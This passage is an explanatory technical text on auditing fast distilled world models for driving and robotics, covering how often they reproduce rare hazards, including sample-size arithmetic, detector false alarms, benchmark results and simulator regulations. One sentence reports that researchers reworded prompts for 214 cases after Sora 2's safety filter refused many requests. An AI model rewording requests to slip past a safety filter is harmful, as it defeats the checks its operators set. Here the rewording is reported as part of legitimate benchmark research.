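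Unrestricted changes to the noise soon make it unlike anything the model saw in training, and the videos become incoherent. StressDream therefore penalises noise that has an unusual length, correlations between its values or an uneven mix of spatial frequencies. Vista's noise has 921,600 values, so its typical length is 960, and random draws differ from that by only about 0.7.

For five uncommon driving events, 20 rounds of adjustment matched the requested event better than the best of 40 random samples. In robot manipulation, the world model predicted 94 of 100 real failures with adjustment, up from 54 with random sampling. Seo and colleagues then gave less weight to demonstrations that StressDream could turn into failures, and the resulting policy succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 39% for a policy trained with equal weights.

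All of these tests used 50-step models. Adjusting the noise 20 times took about 30 minutes for one Vista clip, so a few-step student would make the search much faster and might also allow exact gradients. But the search could find only outcomes the student can still generate.

In one experiment, StressDream could not make the original Vista model, which had no training on collisions, produce them. The other vehicle in one example disappeared instead of being hit. Even random samples from a version trained on collision footage matched the request better than steered samples from the original.

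### Why finding an event does not give its probability

Finkel and O'Gorman distinguish rare-event sampling, which keeps track of probabilities, from optimisation, which looks for the most extreme event. StressDream is an optimisation method. A successful search shows that the model can produce a collision from a given starting state, but not whether one noise vector in 100 or one in a billion would lead to it.

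The penalties on unusual noise can't be used to estimate how probable a collision is. Suppose a collision requires a value of at least 4.75 along one direction in Vista's noise, which has a probability of one in a million. A value of 4.75 adds about 0.01 to the noise vector's length of 960. A value of at least 10 has a probability of less than one in $10^{23}$, but a value of 10 adds only about 0.05. The length ordinarily varies by 0.7, so both noise vectors would look typical.

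Knowing that a failure is possible may be enough to train a cautious policy. Without probabilities, though, the policy may become too cautious, as it can when hazards are oversampled. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because StressDream changes the noise only locally and the scorer can be wrong.

The search could still help with estimation. If it finds a noise vector that produces a collision, researchers could shift an importance-sampling proposal in that direction and weight the samples to estimate the collision's probability. No published study appears to have tried this on a distilled world model. A direction found from one starting point might also miss other ways the same collision could happen.

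### Sampling error and model error

All these methods estimate $q(A)$, the student's probability. The difference between an estimate and the real probability $r(A)$ has two parts:

$$\hat q-r(A)=\underbrace{\hat q-q(A)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{q(A)-r(A)}_{\text{model error}}$$

More rollouts shrink the first part and leave the second unchanged. Suppose a hazard really occurs ten times in every 10 million rollouts' worth of driving, but only once in every 10 million of the student's rollouts. The table shows what a developer would typically find by counting:

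| Rollouts | GPU-years | Hazards found | 95% range, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.28 | 0 | 0 to 30 |
| 10 million | 2.8 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 100 million | 28 | 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 280 | 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

Only the smallest test gives a range that includes the real value of 10. The larger tests measure the student more precisely, which would make a developer more confident in a figure that is ten times too low.

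If a world model gives a rare outcome the wrong probability, better sampling methods would only reach the same wrong estimate sooner. Finkel and O'Gorman checked their estimates against a longer run of the same atmospheric model, which is the right test of sampling error but can't detect errors in the model. They describe rare-event sampling as a way to reduce variance without adding bias, and say there is reason to doubt whether machine-learning models can represent physics outside their training data.

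If the student's probability for a hazard is exactly zero, no noise vector leads to it. Every term in the importance-sampling sum is then zero, whatever the weights. Splitting reaches a threshold that no descendant can pass, and a noise search finds nothing. A developer could get a positive estimate by fitting a curve to the student's near misses and extending it to collisions. That estimate would come from the assumed shape of the curve, and it would omit any kind of accident for which the student also produces no near misses. Evidence about the missing hazard has to come from outside the student, such as from its teacher or recordings of real accidents.

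## Auditing a fast world model before it trains a policy

Auditing a fast world model means gathering evidence from outside that model before anyone relies on a policy trained in it. Safety engineers already define hazards in advance, check simulators against physical tests and retest vehicles outside simulation. But no developer appears to have published a comparison of hazard rates between a teacher model and its distilled student, so the procedure below for making one is a proposal built from standard statistics.

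| Step | Inputs | Test | How it can mislead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define hazards and a detector | Incident reports, safety guidance, labelled clips | Measure misses and false alarms on each model's clips | False alarms outnumber hazards | Hazard definitions are established; separate detector checks for teacher and student are proposed |
| 2. Estimate the teacher's rates | Fixed starting states, actions and guidance setting | Count hazards | Too few hazards to count | Standard statistics, proposed for this use |
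| 3. Compare the student | The same states and actions, and the same noise if possible | Estimate the retention ratio and its range | Opposite changes in different situations cancel | Proposed |
| 4. Compare both with real incidents | Incidents kept out of training, with a count of uneventful cases | Compare rates, and outcomes after a known trigger | Reports leave out the uneventful cases | Established for simulators in general |
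| 5. Retest the trained policy | Another simulator, a test track, the road | Compare how, when and under what conditions it fails | The second simulator has the same omission | Established |

### Choosing what to count

"Collision" is too broad a definition, because an increase in one kind of collision can hide the loss of another. "Contact with a pedestrian at 5 metres per second or more, within 20 seconds of starting a left turn past a parked van" is narrow enough to count. The developer should set the definitions before seeing the student's results, since a small change in the speed threshold could turn a failure into a pass.

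Incident reports and safety manuals are a better source of hazards to test than a language model alone. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026), a benchmark of dangerous robot actions, had five language models write accident scenarios with and without such documents. People judged 26% of the scenarios written without the documents to be infeasible, compared with 14% of those written with them.

Ma and colleagues suggest deciding which outcomes matter by checking whether including an outcome changes the ranking of the available actions. An auditor can set the pass mark the same way. In the earlier speed example, the lowest safe retention ratio was 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how much driving fast saved. A single pass mark for all hazards would therefore be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others.

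### When false alarms outnumber hazards

Nobody can watch a million rollouts, so a detector has to pick out the likely hazards. Take a detector that finds 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe rollouts. For a one-in-10,000 hazard, it would flag the following in a million rollouts:

| | Teacher | Student that has lost half the hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards flagged | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
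| Total | 1,090 | 1,045 |

The student has lost half its hazards, but the total count falls by only 4%, about the size of the random variation between two such counts. Detecting the loss reliably from the totals would take about 8.3 million rollouts per model, 18 times as many as with a perfect detector.

More rollouts do not help if the detector performs differently on the two models. If its false-alarm rate is 0.105% on the student, the 50 extra false alarms cancel out the drop in detected hazards. If the student's cleaner images halve the false-alarm rate, the total drops to 590 even when the student has kept every hazard.

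The practical remedy is to have people review every flagged clip. Once they remove the false alarms, detecting a halving takes about 510,000 rollouts per model. The detector would flag about 1,100 clips across both models, which one person could review in 18 hours at a minute each. Reviewers should not know which model made each clip, which is why Lai and colleagues shuffled the videos from all their systems together.

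Reviewing flagged clips cannot reveal the hazards the detector missed. The teacher's million rollouts would contain only about ten of these, so a random check of 10,000 unflagged clips would probably find none. A developer could measure the miss rate by having each model generate hazards on request and counting how many the detector finds. But requested hazards may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones, in which case this test would underestimate the miss rate.

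Current automated judges are far less accurate than this example assumes. In *ICAT*, Gemini 3.0 Pro agreed with people on 80.6% of outcome severity scores. A newer version reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51, where 1 is perfect. Such a judge may be good enough to compare common failures, but not to count one-in-10,000 events. If a physics engine tracks every road user, it can detect collisions directly, and the developer needs a video detector only for other hazards.

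### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Hazard counts vary by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half whatever its mean, which gives a simple formula for the size of the test. To detect a retention ratio of $\rho$ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and equal numbers of rollouts, the expected number of teacher hazards must be about

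$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{2\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}$$

For a halving, this number is 46. If the hazard occurs in one of every 10,000 rollouts, that means 460,000 rollouts per model. At the speeds given earlier for *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the student would need about 47 GPU-days. A version with 50 denoising steps would need about 2.3 GPU-years, or eight or nine days on 100 GPUs. For a one-in-a-million hazard, the rollouts and GPU time would be 100 times larger.

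Smaller losses are much harder to detect. A ratio of 0.8 takes about 350 expected teacher hazards. At the other extreme, an exact test can detect a complete loss with about eight. (The formula is too optimistic for counts that small.)

Because the student is faster, the developer can reduce total compute by running more student rollouts and fewer teacher rollouts. Quadrupling the student rollouts lowers the number of teacher rollouts needed to 290,000 and the total compute from 2.4 GPU-years to about 1.8.

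A small test would usually miss a real difference, so finding none does not show that the student is faithful. It is better to approve the student only if the whole 95% range for its retention ratio lies above the pass mark. With 46 hazards from each model, that range runs from about 0.66 to 1.5, which rules out a halving. At that sample size, a student with a true ratio of 1 would clear a pass mark of 0.5 about nine times in ten.

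Testing many hazards also produces false findings. If a developer tests 20 hazards separately at the 5% level and the student has preserved all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests reduces that chance to at most 5%, but detecting a halving in any one hazard's frequency then requires 87 teacher hazards of that type instead of 46.

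These figures apply to one defined mix of starting states. Forty-six hazards spread over 46 junctions provide almost no information about any single junction, so a developer who cares about a particular one has to test it separately.

### Running both models on the same noise

A consistency student learns to map each noise vector to the same output as its teacher, so the developer can run both models on the same noise and look at the cases where only one produces the hazard. This test needs fewer samples because most of the chance variation affects both models equally and cancels out.

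If the student loses half of the teacher's hazards and creates none elsewhere, the test needs about 16 expected teacher hazards to detect the change instead of 46, which reduces the teacher's rollouts from 460,000 to 160,000. The reduction is smaller when the student also creates hazards. If it loses 70% of the teacher's hazards and creates new ones equal to 20% of the teacher's total, the test needs about 28 expected teacher hazards.

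The developer saves more by reusing the noise vectors that give hazards in the teacher. Once they have found these vectors, they can store the random seeds and run every new version of the student on them. OmniDreams would take about 15 minutes to generate a hundred 20-second rollouts on one GPU.

The share of these hazards that the student keeps is not the retention ratio, because the student may produce hazards from other noise vectors. Let $k$ be the share of the teacher's hazards that the student reproduces from the same noise, and let $s$ be the share of the student's hazards that the teacher reproduces. The probability that both models produce the hazard is $k\,p(A)$, and it is also $s\,q(A)$, so

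$$\frac{q(A)}{p(A)} = \frac{k}{s}$$

To estimate $s$, the developer runs the student on fresh noise until it has produced, say, 100 hazards, then runs the teacher on only those 100 noise vectors. If the student reproduces 45 of 100 teacher hazards and the teacher reproduces 90 of 100 student hazards, the retention ratio is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, with a 95% range of about 0.40 to 0.63. Both counts are needed because a student can produce hazards as often as the teacher but from different noise vectors. If half the hazards moved this way, the first count alone would suggest that the student had lost half of them, even though its retention ratio was 1.

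The formula requires a representative sample of hazards from each model. Splitting can provide one with fewer rollouts than plain counting, provided the developer tracks the rollouts' weights. A search that pushes noise towards a collision doesn't produce a representative sample, because the collisions it finds may be unusually easy or hard for the student to reproduce.

Distribution matching generally does not preserve which outcome each noise sample produces. On noise that gives a hazard in the teacher, even a student that matches the teacher's distribution perfectly might produce one only once in 10,000 tries. Both $k$ and $s$ would then be close to zero, and their ratio would be useless. Developers can check for this first by running both models on ordinary noise. If the student's clip resembles the teacher's clip from the same noise no more than it resembles other teacher clips, they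 have to count hazards separately in each model. They would probably have to do so for OmniDreams, which was distilled by distribution matching.

Even a consistency student can lose the pairing during a long rollout. Each new chunk of video depends on earlier frames, so small differences between the models grow until the models are applying the same noise to different scenes. Adding fresh noise between denoising steps has a similar effect. A developer could restart both models from the teacher's frames shortly before the hazard, but this would test only whether the student can generate the accident from that point, not whether it would reach the dangerous situation by itself.

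### Severity beyond the counted events

Comparing the retention ratio at several severity thresholds reveals a shortened tail until the counts become too small. Statisticians then often fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values above a high threshold $u$:

$$\Pr(S>u+y\mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $S$ is severity, $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excess, and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ means severity has a maximum. By extreme value theory, the excess over a high enough threshold takes approximately this form for a wide range of distributions.

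For illustration, let both models produce impacts above 5 metres per second once in 1,000 rollouts, with $\sigma=3$. The teacher has $\xi=0.1$ and the student $\xi=-0.1$:

| Impact speed above | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 15 m/s | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 58,000 | 0.31 |
| 25 m/s | 1 in 165,000 | 1 in 59 million | 0.003 |

Telling these two shapes apart with 80% power takes about 400 impacts above 5 metres per second from each model, or 400,000 rollouts. Detecting the loss at 25 metres per second by counting impacts would take about 1.3 million rollouts. Counting is as efficient as fitting for detecting the loss at 15 metres per second, so fitting helps mainly with the most severe impacts.

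The fitted probabilities are sensitive to the shape parameter $\xi$. If the teacher's true $\xi$ were 0 instead of 0.1, with the same scale, impacts above 25 metres per second would be only a fifth as common. Refitting with a higher threshold is a useful check, because $\xi$ should stay roughly constant. Like any extrapolation from milder events, the fit also leaves out kinds of crash absent from the fitted events.

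When real outcomes are available, a threshold-weighted version of the CRPS can grade the forecast tail:

$$\int_u^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

As before, $F$ is the forecast distribution and $y$ is the observed value. The integral covers only severities above $u$, so ordinary outcomes don't dominate the score, but the score still penalises forecasts that predict severe events too often.

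Threshold-weighted scores are most useful for starting states that are already dangerous, because they barely penalize a model for omitting a rare hazard. For a hazard of fixed severity with probability $h$, omitting it worsens the expected score by a proportion of $h/(1-h)$. That is 25% when the hazard has a one-in-five chance, but only 0.01% at one in 10,000.

### What real incidents can test

A distilled model that accurately copies a poor teacher would pass every comparison described so far, so the audit also needs real-world data. If a developer can run the simulator as often as needed, enough real-world data to expect about 23 incidents will suffice to detect that the simulator produces them at half the real rate. But accident reports rarely include how often the same situation ended safely, and without that count the developer can't calculate the real rate.

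What reports can supply is a trigger and its consequence. *ICAT* uses them to test whether video models show the consequence when a robot does something dangerous, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. The researchers built 909 cases set in homes, laboratories and factories:

1. A language model extracts a trigger, its consequence and the recommended precaution from each document.
2. Another prompt turns this material into a scene, a robot and a list of actions, leaving the outcome out of the instructions.
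3. An image generator draws the scene before the accident, and people reject drawings that lack an important detail, such as frost on the food.
4. Each video model generates eight continuations, and three people score whether the scene is right, whether the robot carries out the dangerous action and whether the documented consequence follows.

Of the 350 documented risks behind the benchmark's cases, 308 come from standards and safety guidance and only 42 from incident reports, although its full title refers to "incident cases". Three safety experts checked 300 of the cases against their sources, and 251 passed on all counts by majority vote.

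The strongest of the six systems, Google's Veo 3.1, showed the whole chain from scene to consequence in 13.3% of cases, even when the researchers picked the best of its eight videos. In some of the failures, the robot never performed the action. In the 515 cases where the scene and action were right, the documented consequence followed in 121, or 23.5%. OpenAI's Sora 2 showed the consequence in 67 of 387 such cases, and three systems with openly available weights showed it in none of 754.

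An action does not always lead to its documented consequence. Food can go into hot oil without starting a fire, so these percentages are not estimates of $p(A)/r(A)$. The videos were also only five to eight seconds long, which could cut off a late accident. But when reviewers rechecked 1,385 videos with the right action and no documented consequence, only 8.5% showed some other plausible hazard. In the rest, the scene continued safely.

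Many of the same systems could show the hazards when a prompt described them, so the weakness was more in generating hazards the prompt didn't mention than in depicting those it did. Safety filters complicate the comparison for commercial systems. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests, and the researchers reworded the prompts for 214 cases.

Developers could use the cases in *ICAT* to compare a student with its teacher, which the paper does not do. If the teacher showed the consequence in 121 cases and the student in about 60, the difference would be easy to detect. This would test whether distillation weakens the link between a dangerous action and its consequence, but it would not measure how often the dangerous situation arises.

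### Retesting the policy outside the student

After training, the developer should test the policy outside the student model. Another world model provides only a weak test if it learned from the same recordings, because shared data and representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together, as Wang and colleagues warn.

The overall success rate is also too coarse a measure. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in reference environments, then compared how the policies failed. Their most detailed results come from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 rollouts of each policy on each task. They also ran the reference simulator a second time to see how closely it agreed with itself:

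| Measure on RoboTwin | Seven world models | Reference simulator, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |

DW05, the world model with the best success-rate correlation, had a correlation of only 0.052 for where failures occurred. Most of the others did not match success rates well. DreamDojo, whose developers had reported a correlation of 0.995 on fruit packing, scored −0.307 here. The tasks and policies differed, and correlations based on five policies per task are noisy, but the result is still a strong reason not to assume that a simulator validated on one task will be accurate on new ones.

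A world model that misrepresents how a policy fails can lead developers to fix the wrong problem. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing when grasping was the larger problem.

The world models also understated how sharply performance can drop. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points from one scene to the other, then confirmed the differences with fresh runs. The world models predicted too small a change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, a policy's success rate at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was rotated another 20 degrees. Two world models predicted a fall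 of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

The benchmark does not compare a student with its teacher, and the failures it covers are common, but two of its methods would still improve an audit. One is to compare the teacher with itself, using fresh noise, before attributing a difference between student and teacher to distillation. The other is to vary one condition at a time, such as how close the parked van is to the crossing, and find where the policy starts to fail in the student and in the outside test.

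The trained policy may also reach situations that the first audit did not cover. The developer can record the policy's actions and compare the teacher and student again on those actions. In track or road tests, the developer should measure speed and following distance rather than wait for rare crashes.

### What the rules on simulation require

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that simulators are credible. In June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News (2026), the rules require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

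The best-documented requirement is scenario coverage. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by the testing-software company Foretellix, quotes the regulation as demanding "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". Manufacturers must explain their metrics and targets, and assessors consider simulation, track and road tests together. Scenario coverage measures which situations a manufacturer tests, not how often a simulator produces a hazard unprompted.

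The draft of a companion global regulation comes closer, with requirements for the simulator itself. London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers must document their simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and numerical error, and explain differences from real tests. The draft sets no accuracy threshold but requires quality in proportion to the risk. The March 2026 session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) similarly describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria.

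None of these accounts describes a test of whether a simulator produces rare events at the right rate. The duty to document limitations could reasonably cover such a test, since a manufacturer that uses a distilled simulator to estimate crash risk would need to know the simulator's error on crashes. But the manufacturer could also report only the average image error and leave the assessor to ask about rare events.

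IAMTS, an alliance of mobility-testing organisations, has also published a four-step method for validating simulated tests against physical ones. Physical tests can check simulated braking or sensor images, but they rarely include enough accidents to check a simulator's accident rate. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones.

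All of these rules also concern evidence for approving a vehicle, so a developer who uses a student only to train a policy and gathers the safety evidence elsewhere might never have to show an assessor what the student left out.

### Hazards an audit cannot find

An audit counts only the events someone has defined. If nobody thought to include cargo falling from a truck, the audit has no detector for it, and the student model can stop generating it without changing any audit result.

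Reviewers can roughly estimate how much their list leaves out. Suppose they sort 100 of the teacher's hazards into kinds and find eight kinds that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method, then puts about 8% of the hazard probability in kinds that have not yet appeared. This covers only hazards that a broad detector would flag, such as any contact or sudden swerve.

An auditor can also train a classifier to tell the teacher's clips from the student's, then watch the clips it most confidently assigns to the teacher. These might include events that the student has stopped producing. But the classifier may well rely on differences in sharpness or colour instead, and then these clips would reveal nothing useful.

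A passing result applies only to the tested version of the student, with its guidance setting, decoder and memory length. If the developer changed any of these, they would have to repeat at least the comparison with the teacher.

Comparing a student with its teacher cannot reveal that a hazard is missing if the teacher lacks it too. Both counts are zero, so the retention ratio is undefined. A perfect copy of any of the three openly available systems in *ICAT* would match its teacher on every case where the robot carried out the dangerous action, but would never show the documented accident.
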